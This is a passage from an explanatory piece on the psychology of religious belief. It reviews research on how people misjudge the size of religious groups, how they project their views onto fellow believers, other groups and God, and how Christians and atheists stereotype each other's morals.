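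Participants who were more religious gave higher estimates of churchgoing (a correlation of 0.15), as false consensus predicts. But they also gave higher estimates on the other 24 questions, including the percentage of people who live in London (0.23) and the percentage who own more than one house (0.22). The median correlation across all 25 questions was 0.11, so the churchgoing result mostly reflects a general tendency among more religious participants to give higher estimates. Furnham and colleagues suggest that religious people feel threatened by certain groups and so exaggerate their size, but this hardly explains the higher estimates of second-home ownership. Many participants were also guessing about a foreign country, since only 71 of them gave British as their sole nationality.

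### Guesses about religious groups

In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked two representative samples of 1,000 US citizens to guess the size of 43 groups. The typical guesses for the share of American adults were 58% for Christians (the true figure was 70%), 27% for Muslims (1%), 30% for Jews (2%) and 33% for atheists (3%), according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Americans Overestimate Population of Jews and Others*, which reproduces the results. These four guesses add up to 148%, which was possible because people estimated each group separately.

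The true figure of 3% covers only people who call themselves atheists, and respondents may have had a broader group in mind. *Faithless Found* (Mackey, Gallihugh and colleagues, 2025) reports four small surveys from 2020 that asked a total of 764 students and online workers what percentage of Americans were nonreligious, explicitly defined as atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular. The average answers ranged from 38% to 49%, while the true share was about 30%. People still guessed too high, but by 8 to 19 points instead of 30. These answers are a poor measure of how many non-believers people think there are, because many nonreligious Americans are believers.

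### Why small groups seem large

People make the same kind of error about groups unrelated to religion or politics. YouGov's respondents thought 34% of Americans are left-handed, when 10 to 12% are, and that 65% finished high school, when 89% did. They were most accurate about groups that make up about half the population, such as married people. The psychologist David Landy, the political scientist Brian Guay and their colleagues explain this pattern with a model called uncertainty-based rescaling.

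According to the model, people have a rough impression of a group's size but know it may be wrong. They therefore move their estimate towards the prior, which is the size they would guess for a group they knew nothing about. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. For example, a person who has never met a Jew may suspect that her town is unusual.

The model works with odds instead of percentages. The odds of a share p are p ÷ (1 − p), so a share of 3% has odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.031. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%, which suits the purpose, because the first step doubles a group and the second barely changes it. The estimate is a weighted average:

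log-odds of the estimate = w × log-odds of the true share + (1 − w) × log-odds of the prior

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. A person with w = 1 reports the true share, and a person with w = 0 reports the prior whatever the group. Suppose that w is 0.5 and the prior is 30%, which has log-odds of −0.85:

- For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the log-odds are −3.48. The average of −3.48 and −0.85 is −2.16, which converts back to an estimate of about 10%.
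- For a group that makes up 70%, the log-odds are +0.85. The average of +0.85 and −0.85 is 0, which converts to 50%.

The same person, making the same adjustment, more than triples a small group and takes 20 points off a large one.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and YouGov's respondents were much further off. To match their guesses about atheists and Christians, the model needs a weight of 0.24 and a prior of 54%. These values can then predict the guesses about other groups:

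| Group | True share | YouGov guess | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1% | 27% | 27% |
| Jews | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| Atheists | 3% | 33% | 33% (used to set the values) |
| Left-handed people | about 11% | 34% | 41% |
| Black Americans | 12% | 41% | 41% |
| Catholics | 22% | 41% | 45% |
| Christians | 70% | 58% | 58% (used to set the values) |
| People who finished high school | 89% | 65% | 65% |

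The model's estimates are off by 7 points for left-handed people and 4 for Catholics, and are within a point for the rest. Americans' guess about atheists is therefore about what one would expect for any group of that size. Because the weight is low, the guesses also contain little information about the particular group.

### Whether a high guess is a sign of fear

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* that rescaling, the tendency to shift uncertain estimates toward the middle of the scale, explains inflated guesses about minorities better than fear does, though commentators often take such guesses as evidence of fear. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, an article about the group's earlier work, Weisberg concludes that a charge of prejudice needs stronger evidence than an error that ordinary psychology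 already predicts. A Christian who thinks a third of the country is atheist may be afraid of atheists, but the guess is not evidence of that fear.

YouGov tested the fear explanation by comparing members of minorities with everyone else. If fear inflates the guesses, members should be more accurate, since they have no reason to fear their own group. They were usually no more accurate and often less so. Black respondents thought that 52% of American adults are Black, while other respondents thought 39%. First-generation immigrants put their own share at 40%, while other respondents put it at 31%. The true figure was 14%. These differences are ordinary false consensus effects. Rescaling alone does not produce them, because it should affect both groups equally. Either members start from a higher impression of their numbers, perhaps because of who their friends are, or they rely more on the prior.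 YouGov did not report the same comparison for religious groups.

Some psychologists think that rescaling is only part of the explanation. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people notice and remember whatever is rare, so minorities seem larger to them even before they are asked for a number. In their experiments, participants looked at sets of faces, 45% of which were Black, and on average estimated the share at more than 50%. Kardosh and Sklar point out that moving an estimate towards a prior below 50% cannot push it above 50%, but YouGov's figures fit a prior slightly above 50%.

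Kardosh and Sklar also found that participants overestimated the number of Black faces more than the number of White faces when each made up 25% of the set, which is harder to explain by rescaling. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues had disputed that result when it first appeared, in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), noting that people also overestimate the number of blue marbles when they are a minority among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar have since cited a further replication and accept that both mechanisms probably contribute.

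This dispute matters less for atheists than for Muslims or Jews, because people can notice a headscarf or a skullcap in a crowd but cannot see disbelief. If atheists seem more numerous because they are memorable, people must be remembering them from conversation and the media.

### Guesses about the parties

Americans also associate religion with politics, and here there is better evidence of errors about particular groups. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, a paper published in its final form in 2018, surveyed 1,000 Americans in March 2015 about the supporters of the two main parties:

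| Question | True share | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 43.7% | 43.2% |

Respondents overestimated the share of Democrats who are atheists or agnostics, and Republicans overestimated it by 11 points more than Democrats did. Members of both parties also overestimated the share of evangelicals. The true shares came from 2012 surveys and may have changed slightly by the time of the poll.

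Ahler and Sood ran an experiment with 382 online workers to test three explanations for why people overestimate some groups' shares of a party. The first was that people exaggerate deliberately to express dislike of a party. Some participants could earn 5 cents, on top of a base payment of 25 cents, for each answer within five points of the truth. They estimated that 29.5% of Democrats were atheists or agnostics, against 29.6% for participants without the bonus. The second explanation was that people do not realise that percentages must add up to 100. When an on-screen counter forced their answers to do so, the estimate fell only to 25.9%. The third was that people know the parties well enough but not the country. When participants saw each group's true share of the population, the estimate rose to 34.7%, though some of the rise may have come from replacing a text box with a slider.

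Rescaling predicts that people will overestimate a group of 8.7%, and it could account for the gap between the parties if Republicans know less about Democrats and therefore rely more on the prior. It cannot explain the errors about groups that do not fit a party's image. When the answers had to add up to 100, participants thought that 12% of Republicans were non-Christian or had no religion. The true figure was 19%, and rescaling should make a group of that size look larger. Participants also thought that 26% of Democrats were Protestant, when 45% were. They seem to have pictured Republicans as religious and Democrats as secular, and so underestimated how many did not fit that picture.

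People who followed political news most closely gave the most exaggerated estimates of how many Republicans are evangelical and how many Democrats are atheist or agnostic. Ahler and Sood suspect that the media contributes to these misperceptions, though their survey cannot show whether the news habits or the misperceptions came first. Claassen, Djupe and colleagues (2019) asked similar questions in three national surveys, and the answers varied enormously. They worry that exaggerated beliefs about a religious divide between the parties could help to create one.

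### Rescaling and false consensus

Rescaling can look like false consensus in a minority and hide it in a majority. Suppose that 84% of a country's adults believe in God and 16% do not, which is close to the American figures. Suppose also that everyone has an accurate impression of these shares but rescales it with a weight of 0.5 and a prior of 30%. When asked to estimate the size of their own group, non-believers say 22%, which is 6 points too high, and believers say 60%, which is 24 points too low. This looks like false consensus among non-believers and the opposite among believers, although neither group has projected its own views onto others.

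The false consensus effect is defined by subtracting one group's estimate from the other's, which avoids this problem if both groups estimate the same thing. Both groups in this country say 60% when asked for the share of believers, so the difference is zero. But if the researcher asks each group only about itself, believers say that 60% believe, and non-believers say that 22% do not. The non-believers' answer implies that 78% believe, so believers seem to think belief is 18 points rarer than non-believers do, a false uniqueness effect that comes from the question.

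If people project their own beliefs onto others, believers might estimate the share of believers at 66% while non-believers estimate it at 54%. This 12-point gap is a false consensus effect, even though believers underestimate their actual share of 84% by 18 points. Checking only whether believers overestimate their own numbers would therefore miss the effect.

Rescaling also shrinks the effect. In the earlier example of a town with friendships strongly sorted by belief, believers had the impression that 74% of adults believe, and non-believers that 24% do. After rescaling with the same weight and prior, their answers would be about 52% and 27%, which halves the gap. Believers and non-believers can therefore have very different impressions of the country even when a survey finds only a modest gap between their answers.

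### How many atheists there are

All these comparisons depend on the true figure, which is disputed for non-believers. People may hide their disbelief from pollsters. In *How Many Atheists Are There?* (2018), the psychologists Will Gervais and Maxine Najle tried to get around this by estimating the number of atheists without asking anyone to admit to being one.

Gervais (2017) explains the unmatched count technique. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a list of bland statements, such as "I play the banjo", and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The other group does the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. If the first group's average is 2.8 and the second group's is 2.9, the sensitive statement must be true of about 10% of people, though no individual has revealed whether it is true of them.

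Gervais and Najle ran two versions, each with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Why Evolution Is True's *Are there more American atheists than we thought?* (2017) sets out the results, with 95% intervals in the third column:

| Version | Estimated non-believers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Count the statements that are *not* true of you, including "I believe in God" | 32% | 11% to 54% |
| Count the statements that are true of you, including "I do not believe in God" | 20% | 6% to 35% |
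| Both together | 26% | 13% to 39% |
| Direct question in the same surveys | 17% | 14% to 20% |

If 26% is right, about a third of American non-believers hid their disbelief even in an anonymous online survey. But the range for the combined estimate includes 17%, so perhaps almost none did.

The ranges are wide because people differ in how many of the bland statements apply to them, which adds noise unrelated to belief in God. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each list goes to 1,000 people, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of less than 2 points, though the answer may be more biased than the list estimate.

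The most serious objection to the method comes from the study's own check. Some participants saw a list with the statement "I do not believe that 2 + 2 is less than 13", which should be true of nobody, but the method estimated that it was true of 34%. Why Evolution Is True's *How many atheists are there in the U.S.?* (2019) quotes Gervais and Najle calling this their "most damning result". Many people probably misread the double negative, but they could also misread "I do not believe in God", which is another negative statement in a list that people skim. The method also estimated that 0% of Republicans were non-believers, although some had said directly that they did not believe. In its favour, it estimated that almost exactly 100% of people who called themselves atheists, and 13% of everyone else, were non-believers.

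Critics outside the field raised other objections. The Catholic League, an American advocacy group, said the method assumes that the two groups of participants are alike. Random assignment largely solves this problem, and the wide ranges allow for the remaining chance differences. The League's criticism of dividing everyone into believers and atheists is stronger. Brooke Hempell of the Barna Group, which does survey research on religion, made a similar point to PJ Media (2017). She agreed that atheism is probably underreported, but said that far more people lack a belief in God than say there is no God. Someone who is unsure could truthfully count neither "I believe in God" nor "I do not believe in God" as true of her. She would then be a non-believer in the first version but not in the second, which may partly explain why the two estimates are 12 points apart.

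Gervais and the psychologist Azim Shariff planned a larger follow-up in several countries. They predicted that people would exaggerate their belief most in highly religious countries and might even understate it where religion is unusual (University of Kent, *Accurately measuring belief in God around the world*, 2017). An article by the John Templeton Foundation describes their tests of different wordings and the difficulty of recruiting enough people. Results do not appear to be public, so the 26% estimate still comes from one pair of surveys.

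The closeness of the 33% guess for atheists to 26% doesn't show that the public was right. The same respondents guessed that 30% of Americans are Jewish and 27% are Muslim, and nobody takes those guesses as evidence of millions of hidden Jews and Muslims. Americans would probably have guessed about a third whether the true share of atheists was 3% or 10%.

### Feeling outnumbered

People may also have a sense of whether their religious views are in the majority without having a percentage in mind. Measuring this would be useful because believers and non-believers could both feel outnumbered, and one group would have to be wrong. The nearest recent survey asked about religion's influence instead. *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,592 adults in April 2026, in which 61% said religion is losing influence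 in American life and 37% said it is gaining.

The share who see religion gaining had risen 19 points in two years, 28 among Republicans and 14 among Democrats. The number of believers cannot have changed that fast, so the answers must reflect politics or the news more than the number of believers. Both sides also feel pressured. In the same survey, 52% said conservative Christians have gone too far in trying to bring their values into government and public schools, and 48% said secular liberals have gone too far in trying to keep religious values out. About 18% agreed with both.

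In *When private reporting is more positive than public reporting*, Strosser, Jonason and colleagues (2016) reported three studies of attitudes in the United States. They found a link between how common participants thought believers were and how acceptable they thought it was to express good or bad opinions of believers and atheists. The link could run either way. People who think nearly everyone believes may keep quiet about disliking religion, and people who rarely hear religion criticised may conclude that nearly everyone believes.

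## Projection onto one's own group, the other group and God

A churchgoer might wonder what the rest of her congregation, atheists and God each think about assisted dying. She can start from her own opinion each time. How much people rely on their own opinions depends a great deal on whose views they are trying to guess.

### In-groups and out-groups

Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, pooled research on projection onto one's own group and onto other groups. In a typical study, participants rate themselves and then a group on the same list of traits or opinions. The researchers then correlate the two sets of ratings, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they follow exactly the same pattern. The average correlation over 48 studies was 0.46 for in-groups and 0.13 for out-groups, as Riketta and Sacramento (2008) report in *'They Cooperate With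 Us, So They Are Like Me'*. Squaring these averages shows that people's self-ratings account for about 21% of the variation in how they rate their own group and less than 2% of the variation in how they rate another group.

Projection onto in-groups was stronger for groups created in the laboratory than for real social categories. The Bayesian account of projection predicts this, because members of a new group know almost nobody else in it, whereas a lifelong Methodist has met many other Methodists. The strength of projection did not differ noticeably with the order of the questions, or with whether researchers correlated one person's answers across many items or many people's answers to a single item.

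Projecting less onto an out-group is reasonable when the groups differ on the belief in question. It is a mistake when an experimenter has split strangers into two teams by tossing a coin, because each person's own views are then equally good evidence about both teams. Believers and non-believers differ by definition on belief in God, so a believer has no reason to project that belief onto non-believers. But her view that people should keep their promises is some evidence of what non-believers think, and if she ignores it she will underestimate how much the two groups have in common.

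Suppose that 60% of believers and 60% of non-believers in a town support assisted dying. A believer who supports it and knows nothing else should estimate that 67% of believers agree with her, by the same formula as for the newcomer to town. If she does not project onto non-believers at all, she might put their support at 50%. She then overestimates support among believers by 7 points, underestimates it among non-believers by 10 points, and wrongly thinks the two groups differ.

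This double error does not always occur. A believer who opposes assisted dying is in a 40% minority in both groups. By the same reasoning, she would guess that 67% of believers and 50% of non-believers agree with her, so she would overestimate agreement with both groups. She would overestimate her disagreement with non-believers only if she assumed that they tend to hold the opposite view.

Some people assume that groups they see as opponents are unlike them. In a 2005 study by Michael Riketta, students rated themselves and business students on the same traits. Those who saw a lot of conflict between business students and students in their own subject described the business students as roughly the reverse of themselves, while those who saw little conflict described them as similar. Seeing conflict might have led students to exaggerate the differences, or students who already felt different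 might have been quicker to see conflict.

Riketta and Sacramento therefore ran two experiments in which they told some participants that two groups cooperated and others that the groups competed. One experiment used fictitious workgroups in a business scenario, with 49 students in Tübingen, Germany. The other used the psychology departments of two real universities. In both, participants who expected cooperation saw the out-group as more like themselves than those who expected competition did. The researchers adjusted for how desirable each trait was, because people who think well of both themselves and everyone else would otherwise seem to be projecting.

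The researchers also tested whether cooperation affects projection onto an out-group only indirectly. People who cooperate might come to see the two groups as one. For example, members of a church and a humanist society that run a food bank together might start to think of everyone there as volunteers. Projection onto the former out-group would then be ordinary projection onto a larger in-group. But the effect of cooperation did not depend on this, on how similar people thought the groups were, or on how they saw their own group. People therefore seem able to project directly onto an out-group, which some researchers had doubted.

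If the result carries over to religion, Americans who see secular and religious people as opponents in a struggle over public schools will project less onto the other side, or even assume it holds the opposite views. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments judged a religious out-group, and a rivalry between psychology departments is milder than a dispute over abortion.

In some kinds of reasoning about other minds, the difference between groups is small or absent. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (2018) concerns the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact find it hard to predict the behaviour of someone who does not. Among 872 participants, the bias was slightly smaller when the other person belonged to an out-group, but the difference became statistically significant only after the researchers added data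 from an earlier study. This is little evidence against the meta-analysis, because knowing a fact is different from holding an opinion, but it suggests that group membership matters most when people are guessing at traits and attitudes.

### Estimating what God thinks

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) ran seven studies, reported in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, to test whether people similarly attribute their own opinions to God.

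The first four studies were surveys, whose participants included rail commuters in Boston, undergraduates at the University of Chicago and a nationally representative sample of Americans who answered online. Participants gave their own positions on important social and ethical issues, then estimated the positions of God and of other people, among them Bill Gates, the baseball player Barry Bonds, President George W. Bush and the average American. In all four, participants' own views correlated more strongly with the views they ascribed to God than with those they ascribed to other people.

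These surveys cannot show why believers' own views resemble the views they attribute to God. A believer may oppose abortion because her church taught her that God does, in which case her idea of God's view shaped her own. The fifth and sixth studies addressed this by changing people's own views. In one of them, participants wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it to a video camera, which tends to shift speakers' opinions. The researchers asked about their views before and after. When participants' own views changed, their estimates of God's view changed too, while their estimates of other people's views changed less consistently.

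This is the paper's best evidence that people's own views shape what they think God believes. It is not conclusive, because a participant who filled her speech with religious arguments may have first changed her mind about what God believes, and then changed her own view of the death penalty as a result.

In the seventh study, participants thought about their own beliefs, God's beliefs and another person's beliefs while in a brain scanner. Thinking about God's beliefs produced a pattern of activity similar to thinking about their own, and different from thinking about the other person's. It also activated regions associated with thinking about oneself more than thinking about the other person's beliefs did. The scans add less than the speech experiment because they don't show which belief came first. Someone who had fully absorbed her church's teaching might produce the same pattern.

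Part of the result follows from what most believers mean by God. If a woman thinks that the death penalty is wrong and that God is never mistaken, she must conclude that God thinks so too. She has no such reason to ascribe her view to Bill Gates. A believer with perfectly consistent opinions would therefore show a perfect correlation between her own views and those she attributes to God, so the high correlations in the surveys are not in themselves a sign of bad reasoning. But if she worked out God's view from her own, she cannot treat God's agreement as further support for her opinion. Epley and colleagues compare God's presumed views to a faulty compass, which may send people further in the direction they are already facing.

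The studies measured what people infer about God, and they leave open whether God exists and what God thinks. A believer could reply that God gave people a conscience, so consulting it is the right way to learn his will. One difficulty for this view is that an afternoon of speech-writing can change people's conclusions about God's will. According to the University of Chicago's press release on the study, people who are unsure of their own views may also use God's presumed views as a guide.

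### Two versions of Jesus

Thirty-five years after his sandwich-board experiment, Lee Ross and two colleagues surveyed 474 American Christians (213 liberal, 261 conservative) for *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views* (Ross, Lelkes and Russell, 2012). Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), then placed Jesus where they thought he would be if he were alive today. Liberals put themselves at 21 and Jesus at 27, while conservatives put themselves at 77 and Jesus at 73.

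The survey also covered particular issues. The table shows how far apart the average liberal and the average conservative were, first in their own views and then in the views they ascribed to Jesus:

| Topic | Gap in own views | Gap in views ascribed to Jesus | Correlation between own view and Jesus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in general | 56 points | 46 points | 0.70 |
| Taxing the rich to help the poor | 45 points | 43 points | 0.69 |
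| Easier citizenship and services for illegal immigrants | 42 points | 37 points | 0.57 |
| Gay marriage | 54 points | 45 points | 0.75 |

The correlation was 0.63 for abortion. For politics in general, it was 0.76 among people who identified strongly as Christians and 0.55 among the rest. All three are above the average of 0.46 for in-groups, but that average comes from studies with varied methods, so the comparison is rough.

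Ross and colleagues see this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding views that clash. A Christian who opposes welfare spending and reads that Jesus told his followers to care for the least fortunate can ease the tension by imagining that Jesus would oppose it too. The survey was correlational, so some participants may instead have taken their politics from their idea of Jesus.

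Projection did not explain all of the answers. Both liberal and conservative Christians placed Jesus to the left of themselves on taxes and immigration, and to the right on gay marriage and abortion. (The paper's abstract states part of this the wrong way round.) The two groups seem to share some knowledge of Christian teaching, which moved their answers in the same direction even where it conflicted with their own views. They also differed markedly in which issues they considered central to their faith, which was partly how they dealt with the remaining conflict.

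### Different pictures of the same God

Christians who agree that there is one God may still have quite different ideas of him. In *The faces of God in America*, Jackson, Hester and Gray (2018) looked for such differences in 511 American Christians, about a quarter of them African American, using a technique called reverse correlation. They started with a blurry face, the average of 50 faces that together matched the US population in age, race and gender. A computer added random visual noise to it to make pairs of slightly different faces. Each participant saw 300 pairs and picked the face in each that looked more like God. The researchers averaged the chosen faces to produce an image of God, and the rejected ones to produce what they call an "anti-face".

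Three groups of 400 online workers, who did not know the hypotheses, then each compared a different set of the images. They rated God's face as younger, more masculine, whiter, more attractive, more intelligent and more loving than the anti-face, but no more powerful.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the images from the most conservative third of participants with those from the most liberal third, after adjusting for age, race, gender and attractiveness. The conservatives' God looked older, more masculine, wealthier and more powerful, while the liberals' God looked more loving and more African American. They suggest that conservatives want a God who can keep order and liberals want one who encourages tolerance.

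Participants also saw God as somewhat like themselves. Older people pictured an older God, and people who rated themselves as attractive pictured a more attractive one. African Americans pictured a God who looked slightly more African American, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Men and women pictured an equally male God, so people do not project every feature of themselves.

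These results are less solid than the many significant differences suggest. Each comparison is between two composite images, and any small difference between two images becomes significant if enough people rate them. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and rely on the many separate ratings that fit their predictions. They also describe the differences as subtle. Some participants may have been picturing Jesus, which would explain why God looked loving but not especially powerful. The researchers did not ask about denomination, so some of the political differences might come from what different churches teach, although one might then expect God's face to vary by region, and it did not.

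Jackson and colleagues call these differences "hidden disagreements" because, they say, American Christians often assume that they agree about God. Christians may well assume this, and strong projection onto in-groups would help explain why, but the researchers never asked participants how they thought other Christians pictured God. The study is evidence that fellow believers disagree, but it did not test whether they underestimate how much. Participants in the survey about Jesus also did not estimate how many other Christians shared their version of him.

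### Other believers' faith looks weaker

One recent project asked believers about the strength of their fellow believers' faith, not its content. Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, studied what happens when people ask God for something and do not get it. Participants read short stories in which a devout person prays for a place at a chosen school, a parent's recovery from cancer, or a parent's safe return from a flight, and the prayer either succeeds or fails. Participants then rated how the person's belief would change, from −3 (definitely decrease) to +3 (definitely increase).

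In one online survey, 300 Christians, 300 Muslims and 200 Hindus judged a fictional member of their own religion. In another, 200 people from each religion imagined that the same things had happened to them. This is how they thought a failed prayer would affect belief:

| Religion | Effect on a fellow believer | Effect on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | Belief weakens | Belief grows slightly |
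| Muslims | Belief grows very slightly | Belief grows more |
| Hindus | Belief weakens | Belief weakens less |

In all three religions, people expected their own faith to hold up better than other people's. Interviews from an earlier part of the project, in China, showed the same attitude. Of 46 Christians, 14 said unanswered prayers could shake a believer's faith, and two thirds mentioned either that or life's setbacks in general. Many of those who said so added that their own faith had survived such disappointments or grown stronger.

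Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. People generally think outside influences such as advertising affect others more than themselves, perhaps to protect their self-image. They also know their own reasons for believing but can only guess at other people's. Some participants may also have wanted to look pious, to the researchers or to themselves.

The people who judged others and the people who judged themselves came from separate surveys, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both surveys were limited to people who took part in public and private religious activities. Such people may really be more devout than most, although the stories described the fictional believers as devout too. Most importantly, participants predicted changes in belief, and the surveys did not measure actual changes. If believers do lose some faith after a failed prayer, participants may have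 been right about others and wrong about themselves.

Research on prejudice shows a similar pattern. In *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, Narciso, Mendonça and Mata found that people think they are less prejudiced than others, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, though the difference varied enormously between studies.

People assume that others share their beliefs but hold them less firmly. These assumptions are compatible because the first is about what others believe and the second is about how strongly they believe it. A Muslim can be sure that everyone at his mosque believes that God answers prayers, and suspect that many of them would waver if their own prayers went unanswered.

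People can project their own devotion onto others and still consider themselves more devout. Suppose three churchgoers rate their own devotion at 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and rate the typical member of their church at 7, 5 and 3. Each thinks the typical member is 2 points less devout than she is. But the churchgoers who rate themselves higher also rate the typical member higher, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. Projection is this pattern across people.

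These churchgoers underrate one another's devotion, whereas pluralistic ignorance about hell would lead them to overrate it. A woman in the church could make both errors, thinking her faith would survive a tragedy better than her neighbours' would and also that she is the only one with doubts about hell.

Non-believers expected failed prayers to weaken faith more than believers expected. In the online survey, 100 atheists judged the Christian stories, and for some of them they expected a failed prayer to weaken belief more than a successful one would strengthen it. Christians expected the opposite. Hong and colleagues conclude that non-believers may overestimate the effect, but they base this on a comparison with Christians' predictions, and Christians may be too optimistic about one another. Knowing believers personally may help non-believers predict their reactions. In China, a 20-year-old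 non-believer with religious parents said that her family prays before important events, explains away disappointments and prays again the next time. She thought that only something truly devastating would shake their faith, which is close to what many believers said about themselves.

### Agreement among non-believers

There is little evidence on whether non-believers overestimate agreement among themselves. The atheists in the prayer study judged only Christians, and the studies of God and Jesus were about believers' ideas. Research on in-groups gives some reason to expect that non-believers do overestimate it, since people project even onto groups that an experimenter has just invented. Non-believers therefore need not feel part of a community to project onto each other.

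People who expect their own group to share their views could easily be wrong. An American atheist who thinks of the religiously unaffiliated as her group and expects them to share her disbelief will be wrong about more than half of them, because they are believers. Even people who do not believe in God may disagree about whether anyone can know that God does not exist, whether religion does more harm than good, or whether anything survives death.

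A cheap survey could test this by asking non-believers how many other non-believers share their answers to such questions, and asking believers how many fellow believers share theirs, including their views of what God is like. Without those figures, nobody can say which group overestimates its own unity more.

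## What believers and non-believers get wrong about each other's morals and politics

In a 2019 Pew poll, 44% of Americans said belief in God is necessary for morality, as Ståhl (2021) notes in *The amoral atheist?* That year, 60% were willing to vote for a qualified atheist for president, while at least 93% would vote for a Black, Catholic or Jewish candidate. Ståhl traces this distrust to worries that atheists do not share other people's values, and that even atheists who know right from wrong will misbehave because they do not think a god is watching them.

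Researchers can test whether believers and non-believers misjudge each other's values by having each person answer the same questionnaire first for herself, then as she thinks a typical Christian would, and then as she thinks a typical atheist would. Suppose Christians average 4.0 out of 5 on questions about caring for the weak and atheists average 3.8, but Christians expect a typical atheist to score 2.5. Christians would then be underestimating atheists by 1.3 points.

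Some of that error might come from the atheists, since most people rate themselves as better than average. Atheists also answer as they think a typical atheist would, which helps check for this. If they give the typical atheist a 3.7, few of them can be claiming to be much kinder than their own group, although the group as a whole may still overrate its kindness.

### The values that Christians and atheists ascribe to each other

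Simpson and Rios (2016) used this design in *How Do U.S. Christians and Atheists Stereotype One Another's Moral Values?* They recruited 113 American Christians and 91 non-believers online, counting agnostics as atheists. Their questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (purity and disgust).

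David Briggs reported in HuffPost that when people in the study answered for themselves, Christians scored slightly higher than atheists on care, and the two groups did not differ on fairness. But Christians thought the typical Christian cared much more about compassion than the typical atheist, and that Christians were also ahead on the other four values, including fairness. Atheists thought their own side cared more about fairness.

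Not every error made the other side look worse. Christians overestimated, by about 0.7 points, how much atheists care about sanctity. They thought a typical atheist would score 2.92 on the sanctity questions, while atheists averaged 2.24 for themselves and 2.15 for a typical atheist. (These averages leave out a question about whether God would approve of an action.) Christians still rated their own group higher than atheists. They may have projected some of their own concern onto atheists, or moved an uncertain guess towards the middle of the scale.

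In a second study, 120 Christians and 130 non-believers described the other group's morals in their own words. Atheists wrote more negative than positive comments about Christians. Christians' comments about atheists were more evenly balanced, though they were harsh on the subject of authority, and one called atheists "lawless and destructive". Both groups wrote a lot about care, in both praise and criticism.

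Atheists were the more negative group in the American study, even though many Americans would not vote for an atheist. Uzarevic, Saroglou and Muñoz-García found similar prejudice in Europe when they questioned 1,158 people in three secular Western countries. Believers and non-believers both disliked fundamentalists and anti-gay activists, but atheists and agnostics were also prejudiced against ordinary Christians. Christians in the American study may also have been more careful about what they wrote.

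Some of these errors probably matter more than others. According to PsyPost, Simpson and Rios later found that American Christians who believed atheists are not kind or compassionate tended to be more prejudiced against them. Their views of atheists' fairness, loyalty, respect for authority or sense of sanctity made little difference. If that is right, the prejudice rests on a mistaken belief about compassion, a value on which the two groups scored almost the same. But people who already dislike atheists may also be readier to call them unkind.

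### Where their values do differ

Ståhl compared the values of believers and non-believers in the United States and Sweden, using two American online studies (429 people) and two larger studies that covered both countries (4,193 people). Non-believers gave less weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, values that hold groups together. Differences on care and fairness were minor. The pattern was the same in Sweden, where non-belief is common, so it is not limited to non-believers in devout countries.

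Christians are partly right about atheists' morals. Atheists are less likely than Christians to think an act is wrong because it is degrading or disrespects a parent or the flag. A Christian who regards those as central moral questions might reasonably say that atheists are less concerned with morality as she understands it, but she would be wrong to conclude that they care much less about cruelty or cheating.

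These studies compared the values people say they hold, which they do not always live up to. Evidence on whether religious people behave better is mixed, so the questionnaires cannot settle Ståhl's second worry, about how atheists act when nobody is watching.

### Guessing who committed a crime

*Everything Is Permitted?* (Gervais, 2014) used a well-known logical mistake, the conjunction error, to test whether people associate atheists with murder, since few would say so to a researcher.

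The classic example describes Linda, a single, liberal woman who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose it because the description sounds like a feminist. Fewer people make this mistake when the second option is a bank teller who is a keen big-game hunter. Researchers can therefore use the error rate to measure how well a description fits people's image of a group, without asking them what they think of the group.

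Gervais described a man who tortured animals as a child and went on to murder five homeless people. Participants chose whether he was more probably a teacher, or a teacher who belonged to a particular group. Each participant saw only one group, so the comparison between groups was hidden from them. A second experiment used the same question after a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception, and enjoy it. The table gives the percentage who made the error:

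| Group in the second option | Serial killer | Incest |
|---|---|---|
| Does not believe in God | 49% | 50% |
| Christian | 21% | 5% |
| Muslim | 10% | 15% |
| Hindu | 6% | 10% |
| Buddhist | 3% | 21% |
| Jewish | 2% | 3% |

Three more experiments, which brought the total to 1,152 American online workers, tested other explanations. People linked another disgusting but victimless act with atheists (58%) far more than with any of five ethnic groups (3% to 21%). They linked disloyalty, disrespect, cruelty and cheating with atheists more than with gay men, another group that many Americans condemn on moral grounds. In the last experiment, the killer either did or did not believe in God, and either did or did not belong to a church:

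| | Belongs to a church | Belongs to no church |
|---|---|---|
| Does not believe in God | 41% | 37% |
| Believes in God | 19% | 18% |

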